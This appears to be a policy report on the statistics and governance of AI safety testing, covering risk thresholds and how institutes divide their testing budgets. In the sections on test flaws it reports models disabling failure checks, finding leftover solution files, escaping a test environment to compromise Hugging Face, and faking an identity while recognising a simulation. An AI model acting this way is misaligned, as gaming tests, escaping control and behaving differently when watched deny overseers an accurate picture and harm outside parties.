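Running the same questions again does not remove all the uncertainty in a test result. NIST's *New Report* summarises AI 800-3, in which NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. If a model answered 60% of the questions correctly and gave identical answers every time, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 60%, but its generalised accuracy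 would still be uncertain by 7 points. NIST compared 22 models and found that some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A standard usually needs the generalised figure, because users will ask a deployed system questions that are not in the benchmark.

Safety claims often rest on tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. So, at 95% confidence, 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, testers need about 475 trials in total to claim a rate below 1%. With only 12 clean trials, the true rate could be as high as 22%.

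These calculations assume independent trials, but testers often make a large test by rewording a few questions. Suppose 300 clean trials consist of 30 questions with ten wordings each. If a model always handles all ten wordings the same way, testers have only 30 independent trials, which support a claim of "below 10%". If the results for different wordings are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones and support a claim of roughly "below 5.5%".

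### What the joint exercises found

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise testing models in different languages, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarised for a meeting in Paris. It was meant to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu.

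The exercise on agents followed in 2025 and had two parts:

| | Data leaks and fraud | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested | One large closed model and one small open-weight model | Two open models, E and F |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages, including English | 40 from the Cybench set and 79 from the easier Intercode set |
| Runs per task | One | Ten |
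| Main result | Average pass rates of 46% and 23% | The choice of task set affected scores more than any setting |

Pass rates reached about 99% in the earlier exercise's conversational tests, while the best average for any language in the agent tests was 57%. Seah and colleagues warn that the models and tasks differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. They found no consistent ranking of languages. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

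Language models were poor judges of the agents' behaviour. One model's grades differed from those of human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller model's differed on 23–41%. The models were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. In one case, they classified a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

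A confidence interval does not account for a judge model's grading errors, but testers can correct for them. Suppose a judge model grades 2,000 answers and passes 60%. People then grade a random 200 of those answers and find that the judge wrongly passed 24 and wrongly failed 4. The judge therefore passed a net 20 too many, or 10% of the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 50%. The margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 7 if testers had used only the 200 human grades. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and the Network suggests it in its guidance.

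The correction works only if the human grades are sound, and the human graders also disagreed. Some thought it acceptable for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and others did not. Some gave a pass or fail where others recorded that they couldn't tell. Each institute also graded its own languages, so a strict team could make agents look less safe in its language. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English grades. A future exercise should have two teams grade a shared sample in every language.

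The institutes also used different methods. France's institute rewrote the instructions for the judge model, which had to decide whether each task was malicious even though the testers already knew the answer. South Korea's institute tested models of several sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception on fraud that it could not explain. The judge may have mislabelled some results.

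In the cyber part, the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by 39% but affected Model F much less. Testing every model at the same temperature could therefore handicap one of them, even though it looks fair.

Doubling Model E's computing budget on Cybench hardly helped, even though the model had used up its original budget in 81% of its failed attempts. In the logs, the model often repeated a plan that had already failed. The finding that a larger budget hardly helps may not apply to stronger models, since AISI later found that larger budgets raised success rates in its own cyber tests.

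By February 2026, the Network's members had agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also records that participants could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. Not all members have the same aims. American officials want their work in the Network to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Members have still agreed on how to calculate a confidence interval, but this aim could make it harder for them to agree on which models to test.

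### Tests that stop working

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the questions in its test. A model that can answer 60% of new questions and has memorised a quarter of a public benchmark will score about 70% on that benchmark. Testers can detect this by keeping some questions secret and comparing the two scores, but they need enough secret questions. With 200 public and 200 secret questions, a gap of 10 points is just large enough to rule out chance. With only 50 secret questions, the gap would have to be about 15 points.

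ISED argues that evaluators must withhold a large share of their questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

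A test is saturated when the strongest models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test of a dangerous skill still shows that a model has the skill, but not which of two models is more dangerous. A test that is too hard also fails to distinguish between models. Models E and F solved so few Cybench tasks that the results revealed little about the difference between them.

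Models may also exploit flaws in a test. The Network's examples include searching for answers online, disabling the checks that would reveal a failure and finding a solution file left in the test environment. PYMNTS mentions reports of a more serious case in 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Faulty tests can also make models look weaker than they are. In one Intercode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable, so the faults don't explain every failure, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

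Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the exercise on agents, one model created a false identity and applied for a social security number, then described its work as a simulation that people should use "responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware of being in a simulation. An agent in such a case may have done something harmful because it thought nobody could be hurt, so recognising a test can make a model look less safe as well as safer. Counting only the cases in which a model mentions a test gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

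### What to publish and what to withhold

ISED wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default, because other people can't interpret a score, check its quality or repeat the test without the details. It would withhold dangerous technical material, methods of defeating a model's safeguards and many of the test questions. Even when evaluators withhold these, they should explain how they built and checked the test, and add invented examples if they can.

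ISED also distinguishes between audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other institutes could see more sensitive material, and the developer might need full details of a weakness to fix it.

Keeping test questions secret can also hide an evaluator's carelessness. A developer that disputes a bad result will want to see the questions, but showing them would spoil the test. Another institute could settle the dispute by examining the questions and grades in confidence, which would be more convincing than the evaluator's own assurance.

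ISED warns that rigid report templates could encourage gaming or hold back better methods. A short list of compulsory items avoids most of that problem. Each report should state:

- the claim that the test was meant to check, and the uses it does not cover;
- the model version, provider, settings and tools, and whether safeguards were on;
- the number of distinct questions, the runs per question and any exclusions;
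- the confidence interval, and whether it applies to these questions or to similar ones;
- how often the automated grader disagreed with people, and in which direction;
- any cheating, technical faults or signs that the model recognised the test;
- who paid for the test, and any ties between the evaluator and the developer;
- what the evaluator withheld, why, and who else has seen it.

Before a standard bases any decision on a test, a second institute should run the test on the same model from the written protocol. If each institute draws its own 200 questions from the same pool and the true score is 60%, their results will usually differ by no more than 10 points through chance alone. If the gap is larger, the standard should not use the test until the two institutes have found the cause.

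## How much risk should count as acceptable?

Even when a test result is reliable, someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable, for whom and in return for what, before the system is used. If a model identifies 83% of dangerous drug interactions, a hospital might accept it as a second check on a pharmacist's work but not as a replacement for the pharmacist. Other industries have made such decisions for decades, and parts of their approach carry over to AI.

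### Probability and severity

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills ten people gives one expected death, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills a million. Many people would still worry more about the larger accident, because no society could carry on as before after it.

Organisations often use a risk matrix instead, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Suppose an agency numbers its bands from 1 to 5 and scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood number by its severity number. The lowest likelihood band covers anything rarer than once in 10,000 years, and the highest severity band covers anything that kills more than 1,000 people.

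| Event | Matrix score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 2,000 people, once in a billion years | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.000002 |
| Kills 10 million people, once in 20,000 years | 1 × 5 = 5 | 500 |
| Kills five people, about once a year | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 |

The event that kills 10 million gets the same score as the one that kills 2,000, although its expected death toll is 250 million times higher. The yearly accident gets twice that score, although its expected toll is a hundredth of that of the event that kills 10 million. More bands would help only if the agency could tell a one-in-20,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, which it usually can't do for new technologies.

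Calculating risk as probability times severity is difficult for human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite. The paper proposes the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss, so ALARP alone does not solve the problem. A government would also need to set a maximum acceptable probability of extinction.

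### How British regulators set limits

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces its three bands of risk to the nuclear document that followed. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied them to other hazards, with these indicative limits on one person's risk of death:

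| Band | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP and someone reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, though reasonably practicable measures remain a duty |

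HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people, and a new valve would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent 0.05 expected deaths. If officials value each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. A valve that costs £200,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the plant would probably have to fit it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The plant could refuse a valve that costs £10 million.

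This duty matters more in practice than the upper limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. If the industry had only had to stay below one in 1,000, it could have had about 21 times as many deaths without breaching the limit. Likewise, a frontier developer that only had to meet a fixed limit would have no reason to add a cheap safeguard once its risk was below that limit.

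HSE also considers more than the average risk. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from gas was about one in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk.

The figures rest on political judgements. HSE based its limit for large accidents on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

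Other governments have set different limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a yearly probability of one in 10,000 is unacceptable under one British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels uses one in a billion. These figures come from a survey cited by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The activities differ, but the 100,000-fold gap means older industries have no single limit for an AI institute to copy.

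### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or reconsider a release. One example is the ability to help a novice write a workable protocol for making a pathogen. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, stated as probability and severity, above which the risk is unacceptable. For example, a government might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing £1 billion by more than one percentage point.

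Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider risk thresholds better in principle because they concern the harm itself. A government can use the same unit for cyberattacks and pathogens to avoid accidentally tolerating far more danger from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance also stops a company from seeing its risk estimate before deciding what is acceptable.

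Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if it can release its product only when the estimate is low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. This makes manipulation harder, but errors compound when the stage estimates are multiplied together. If five assessors each underestimate their stage by half, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

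They therefore recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on that capability level, which testers can measure. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds would inform decisions but not determine them.

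Anyone who sets a risk threshold also has to say what it covers. The American space industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch. It later replaced these three limits with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three dangers combined. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but under a single limit nobody can raise it by dividing one danger into several. Separate limits for each developer have the same problem, because the total allowed risk grows with the number of developers. If 15 companies may each add a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, together they may add a yearly chance of about one in 670.

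Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever rivals have already released, every company can call its own contribution small, even though ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a named year, would prevent companies from leaving out the earlier increases.

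### What developers and the EU have adopted

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most thresholds set since then are capability thresholds, and many are vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies the right worry but includes no enforceable number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because its policy referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

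The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories follow these steps for each systemic risk:

1. They estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words.
2. They define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add other measures, such as risk estimates.
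3. They explain why the tiers keep the risk acceptable and what safeguards each tier requires.
4. They compare the model with the tiers and allow a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail.
5. They proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

For example, if a developer's tier begins at a score of 50% on a hacking test, the developer might apply that tier's safeguards at 35%, in case attackers have better tools than the testers.

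Under the code, developers still choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must set their criteria in advance, which stops them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. But a risk estimate can be as vague as "moderate", and two companies could assess equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The code requires companies to follow their own policies but doesn't address whether the public would accept those policies.

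### From a test score to expected casualties

To see what a risk threshold would require, suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each group has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with a new model. A successful attack harms 1,000 people.

50 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 1,000 = 100 additional expected casualties a year

The increase of 100 people harmed per year is an average over many years. The model would add one successful attack per decade on average, and most years would have none. The chance of at least one successful attack in a given year would rise from about 5% to 14%.

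The increase from 0.1% to 0.3% might be estimated from an uplift study. In the earlier virology example, AI raised the share of novices who wrote a workable protocol from 10% to about 34%. If every other stage of the attack stayed equally difficult, the overall chance of success would rise by the same factor, from 0.1% to about 0.34%. But AI might also help with other stages, or the people it helped might be those most likely to fail later.

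All three inputs are uncertain, and these ranges are modest for a threat with so little history:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Increase in the chance of success, in percentage points | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| People harmed per success | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Additional expected casualties a year | 0.2 | 100 | 50,000 |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical when measured as ratios, the combined range is about 3 to 3,800. But the inputs may not be independent, because people may attempt more attacks when success becomes more likely. If the model also doubled the number of attempts to 100, expected casualties would rise by 250 a year instead of 100.

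A regulator can still make a decision from an estimate this uncertain if the whole range falls on one side of the limit. Even with the lowest number of attempts and the smallest increase, the model would add 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one in 500 years. If each attack killed at least 50 people, that rate would be ten times HSE's limit for a major industrial site. This comparison is only an illustration, because the inputs are invented and HSE did not write that limit for AI.

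A strict risk limit can allow less uplift than a realistic study could detect. Suppose a government allowed a model to add at most one successful attack per 1,000 years. With 50 attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success could rise only from 0.1% to 0.102%. If the model helped only with writing the protocol, the share of novices who succeeded at that stage could rise only from 10% to 10.2%. An uplift study would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. No institute could run a study that large, so under a limit this strict, any uplift that a realistic study can detect should trigger safeguards.

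### Can one scale hold a false debt and a mass-casualty attack?

A government could try to compare all harms in money. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully collected about A$751 million. If officials value a prevented death at A$5 million, that sum is equivalent to about 150 deaths. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 150,000 people also means 150 expected deaths a year, so on this scale one year of that risk is as bad as all of Robodebt.

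The sum leaves out much of what was wrong with Robodebt, including the false accusations against people who never paid anything. If the government had repaid everyone promptly, the measured harm would have been close to zero, although it would still have acted unlawfully. The figure for the attack also excludes the effects on a society of losing 150,000 people at once. HSE found no agreed weights even for different kinds of death, such as a child's and an elderly person's, or a death from cancer and one from a less dreaded cause.

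HSE combines several principles. Above the upper limit of risk, it applies a rule of equity that entitles everyone to a certain level of protection, regardless of what others would gain. Below that limit, it mostly weighs costs against benefits. This structure suits AI well because some of the harms in question violate people's rights.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, focuses on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. The committee heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Either practice could pass a cost-benefit test if it saved enough money, which is a good reason not to use such a test to decide what risk is acceptable.

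Every large system makes mistakes, so a rule against all wrongful decisions would ban even benefit systems run by people. The rule should therefore apply to how decisions are made and corrected. A government should never charge debts without legal authority, treat citizenship as a sign of fraud or deny people a way to challenge a decision, however much money it saves. It should treat occasional errors by a lawful system that corrects them quickly as a risk to limit and reduce, much like accidents at work.

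Averages can also hide who bears the harm. If a program wrongly flags 1,000 people in a population of a million, the average risk is 0.1%. If all 1,000 belong to one community of 10,000, its members face a risk of 10%. A limit on the risk to any one group would catch such cases. The stricter limits that American oil and gas facilities have to meet near schools, hospitals and prisons are a precedent for protecting particular groups.

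Irreversible harm calls for a stricter limit than repairable harm of the same expected size, because what people learn from it can't help them repair it. An agency can suspend a benefits program and at least repay the money its victims lost, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. HSE takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur but too much uncertainty to estimate it. It then works from credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one.

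Precaution can also do harm. HSE acknowledges that planning for the worst case can overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose disproportionate costs. Delaying a model that helps to develop medicines could also lead to deaths, which would be as irreversible as any caused by an attack. The case for precaution is strongest where a short delay would provide useful information or protection, such as time to repair software before an open-weight model can attack it.

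So the two harms are better recorded separately, each with its own limits:

| | False benefit debts | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Wrongful debts per 10,000 claimants, overall and by group | Added yearly probability of an attack, by number of deaths |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people on low incomes | Potentially anyone, including people in other countries |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Money yes, distress and deaths no | No |
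| What no benefit excuses | Debts without legal authority or a route of appeal | An added probability above the upper limit |
| What officials may weigh against cost | Further reductions in honest errors | Further safeguards below the upper limit |

Even with separate limits for each harm, an institute with one budget still has to compare harms to decide how much to spend on each. It can do so without pretending that a certain number of false debts equals a death.

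### Who should decide?

Britain has no agreed limits of this kind for AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for the country to define the harms and the acceptable risks. The committee listed the lack of these definitions first among ten gaps. It wants the government to make these decisions, informed by research institutions and accountable to Parliament.

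Twelve days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI in an exchange with the committee's chair, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The principles are human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising the benefits of AI while closing down its risks. None of them sets a limit on acceptable risk. A developer could be fully transparent about a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and independent experts could confirm the figure, without anyone having decided whether that chance is too high.

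Developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, even though they receive much of the benefit and other people bear much of the risk. Technical experts are better placed to estimate the probability of an attack, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many false accusations a saving is worth. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. The committee's answer is better for the largest risks, because voters can remove a government but not a regulator. However, ministers have interests of their own, and a government that hopes AI will bring growth may prefer a loose limit or no published limit.

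Layfield thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", according to HSE's nuclear guidelines. Public opinion can lead to stricter rules than the level of risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers had HSE's governing commission consult on licensing adventure activities. The historic risk of death was low, but the public wanted the controls, and they came into force in 1996. Some would call this an overreaction to one tragedy, but it could also reflect a reasonable view that people who take charge of other people's children owe them more than average care.

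The Canvey Island decision suggests how to divide the work. An institute would estimate the risk and publish the range, ministers would propose a limit and give their reasons, and Parliament would debate it after a public consultation. Some inputs to the AI estimate, including the number of groups trying to carry out attacks, would have to stay secret. Members of Parliament with security clearance could check those inputs and tell their colleagues whether the figures support the published range.

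The danger also extends beyond the reach of a national limit. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and an attack could harm people who had no vote on the British limit. A shared limit would protect more of them, but governments would have to agree on a number, and their limits for industrial accidents already differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

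## How should limited staff and money be divided among the risks?

An institute gets the most from its budget by next funding the test that would prevent the most harm for each extra unit of staff time or money. That test may not address the largest risk, because testing reduces some smaller risks much more than some large ones.

There is little published guidance on how to apply this rule. According to AISI, the Network still considered what evaluators should prioritise an open question in February 2026. IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* (2026) reports that the UN's new scientific panel on AI also found little guidance on making decisions under uncertainty.

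### Benefit systems or frontier models?

Suppose an institute has one free team, which could spend the next year on either of two tests. Benefit systems wrongly harm 20,000 people a year, and auditing them would spare 30% of those people, or 6,000. Testing frontier models would cut by 10% the chance of an event that harms 10 million people. If that event has a yearly probability of p, the frontier test spares, on average:

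p × 10% × 10,000,000 = 1,000,000 × p people a year

The two tests tie when p is 0.6%.

| Yearly probability of the event | Expected number harmed without the test | Spared by the frontier test | Spared by the benefits test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 0.3% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.6% | 60,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |

At an annual probability of 0.3%, the frontier event is the larger risk, with 30,000 expected victims a year against 20,000. The benefits test is still the better use of the team's time because it spares twice as many people.

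The assumption that the frontier test removes 10% of the risk matters as much as the probability of the event. A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, so the 10% might combine a 50% chance of finding a real danger, a 50% chance that the developer or government responds, and a response that removes 40% of the risk. If the chance of a response were 5%, the frontier test would remove only 1% of the risk, and the probability at which the two tests tie would rise to 6%. The benefits test also depends on someone acting on the result, and the Australian officials behind Robodebt went ahead with averaging despite legal advice against it. The example also gives equal weight to each person harmed, whatever the harm. If officials thought the harm from the event was ten times as bad as a wrongful debt, the tie would fall to 0.06%.

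### Why experts fall on both sides of the tie

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The question included laboratory accidents that have nothing to do with AI, so it does not match the worked case exactly. But an institute that used these figures would estimate that the frontier test spares 50 people a year at 0.005% and 10,000 at 1%.

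Forecasters have almost no past cases to count, so they estimate each step of an attack and combine the results. One disputed question is whether a novice can do the laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% without the models and 27% with them, and the median virologist had expected 30% and 40%.

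The forecasters who predicted the trial best still put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, not far below everyone else's estimate. So the disagreement is probably more about other steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Estimates also differ by profession. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, while the median biorisk expert put it at 1%.

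Even the method of averaging affects the answer. The ordinary average of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% is 0.44%, which means the frontier test would spare about 4,400 people a year. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.11%, and the test would then spare about 1,100.

Estimates also change with what models can do. The 46 specialists surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gave a median yearly risk of 0.3% for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers an AI that helps more science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack. In that scenario, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to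 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In both cases the new abilities raise the estimate above the 0.6% at which the two tests tie, so an institute needs to revisit their ranking as models improve.

### Choosing without a reliable probability

Extinction complicates ranking tests just as it complicates setting limits on risk, because a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. Suppose an official counts the 100 trillion future people who would never live if humanity died out. The frontier test would then rank above the benefits test whenever the yearly extinction risk was greater than one in 1.7 billion and the test removed a tenth of it. No evidence could distinguish that probability from zero, so the largest budget would go to whoever proposed the largest disaster. An institute can limit the problem by counting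 only dangers for which it has some evidence at each step.

In practice, the rule also has the opposite bias, because measurable harms such as wrongful debts attract funds more easily than attacks prevented by testing, which nobody can count. The same bias affects the choice of method. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's July guidance, warns that automated grading favours whatever a machine can score easily. Present harms do not always benefit from this bias, because a harm that nobody has paid to measure can seem not to exist. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Jacob Helberg, on the US administration's priorities, as saying that there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination.

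Precaution doesn't require a firm estimate. An institute that follows it would protect people from severe, irreversible harm first, and would choose the frontier test even at 0.01%. This makes sense when waiting would remove the chance to act. But precaution sets no limit on this priority, so a director could use it to justify putting every team on the worst case anyone can describe, even if that allowed 6,000 avoidable wrongful decisions a year. It also gives no way to choose between two catastrophes. In a passage that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also quotes, the investor Martin Casado argues nearly the reverse, that governments should leave existing regulation alone until they understand AI's marginal risks. As a rule for a testing budget, that would be circular, because tests are one of the main ways to learn about those risks.

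Another approach is to minimise the worst regret, meaning the most that a choice could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the true probability is either 0.01% or 1%. If the institute picks the frontier test and the probability is 0.01%, it spares 5,900 fewer people than it would have with the benefits test. If it picks the benefits test and the probability is 1%, it spares 4,000 fewer than it would have with the frontier test. The rule therefore favours the benefits test, and nobody has to say which probability is more likely. However, the result depends heavily on which extremes officials choose to consider. If they allow for 2% instead of 1%, the possible loss from picking the benefits test rises to 14,000 and the rule favours the frontier test.

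An institute can also pay to reduce the uncertainty before it commits the team. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. Suppose the director thinks there is a 30% chance that the probability is 1% and a 70% chance that it is 0.01%. On average the frontier test would spare 3,070 people, so the director would fund the benefits test and spare 6,000. A study that revealed the true figure first would let the director switch when the risk was high:

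70% × 6,000 + 30% × 10,000 = 7,200

If the study always gave the right answer, it would be worth 1,200 people a year, a fifth as much as the benefits test. If it were right only 80% of the time, it would be worth about 130 people a year, because the director would sometimes switch by mistake.

The Active Site trial is a real example. After seeing its results and one another's forecasts, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates covered a notably narrower range. Neither median would change the choice in the worked case. But the forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of the novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did. That result would have raised their median to 0.7%, just past the tie in the worked case. The trial was worth running because it could have changed the decision,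 although it didn't. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) similarly argues that expert disagreement about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is a reason to gather evidence faster.

An institute can seldom calculate a study's value exactly, because it would have to work through every result the study might have and every decision that might follow. *Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026), which applies the idea to the control of AI agents, accepts this and does not require exact values. An institute could instead ask whether any plausible result would change its plan. Delay is the more serious problem, because a study that takes a year is useless against a danger that arrives in six months, and a minister who dislikes a decision can postpone it by commissioning another study.

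### A guaranteed minimum for each area

Institutes usually have several teams to allocate, and the first team in an area tends to achieve more than the fifth. Suppose there are five teams, and each extra team in an area spares half as many people as the one before it. The benefits teams would spare 6,000, 3,000, 1,500, 750 and 375 people. If the institute gives out the teams one at a time, always to the area where the next team would spare more people, it gets this result:

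| Yearly probability of the event | Benefits teams | Frontier teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 3 |

With diminishing returns, the division depends less on the estimate. Raising the probability from 0.3% to 1% moves only one team. But at 0.01% the frontier area gets no teams, so the institute would have no one working on it if the estimate turned out to be too low.

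Guaranteeing each area one team works like insurance. It moves the fifth benefits team to frontier testing, which spares 275 fewer people a year if the true probability is 0.01%, but 9,625 more if it is 1%. The guarantee is worth having if the director thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that the higher figure is right.

It can also protect work meant to do more than prevent harm. Spilsbury, Norgbey and Battaglino (2014), in *Priority setting for evaluation*, rank possible evaluations by criteria that reflect the usual purposes of evaluation, including accountability, learning and better operations. An audit of a benefits system may deserve funds even when it finds few errors, because citizens are entitled to know how the state makes decisions about them.

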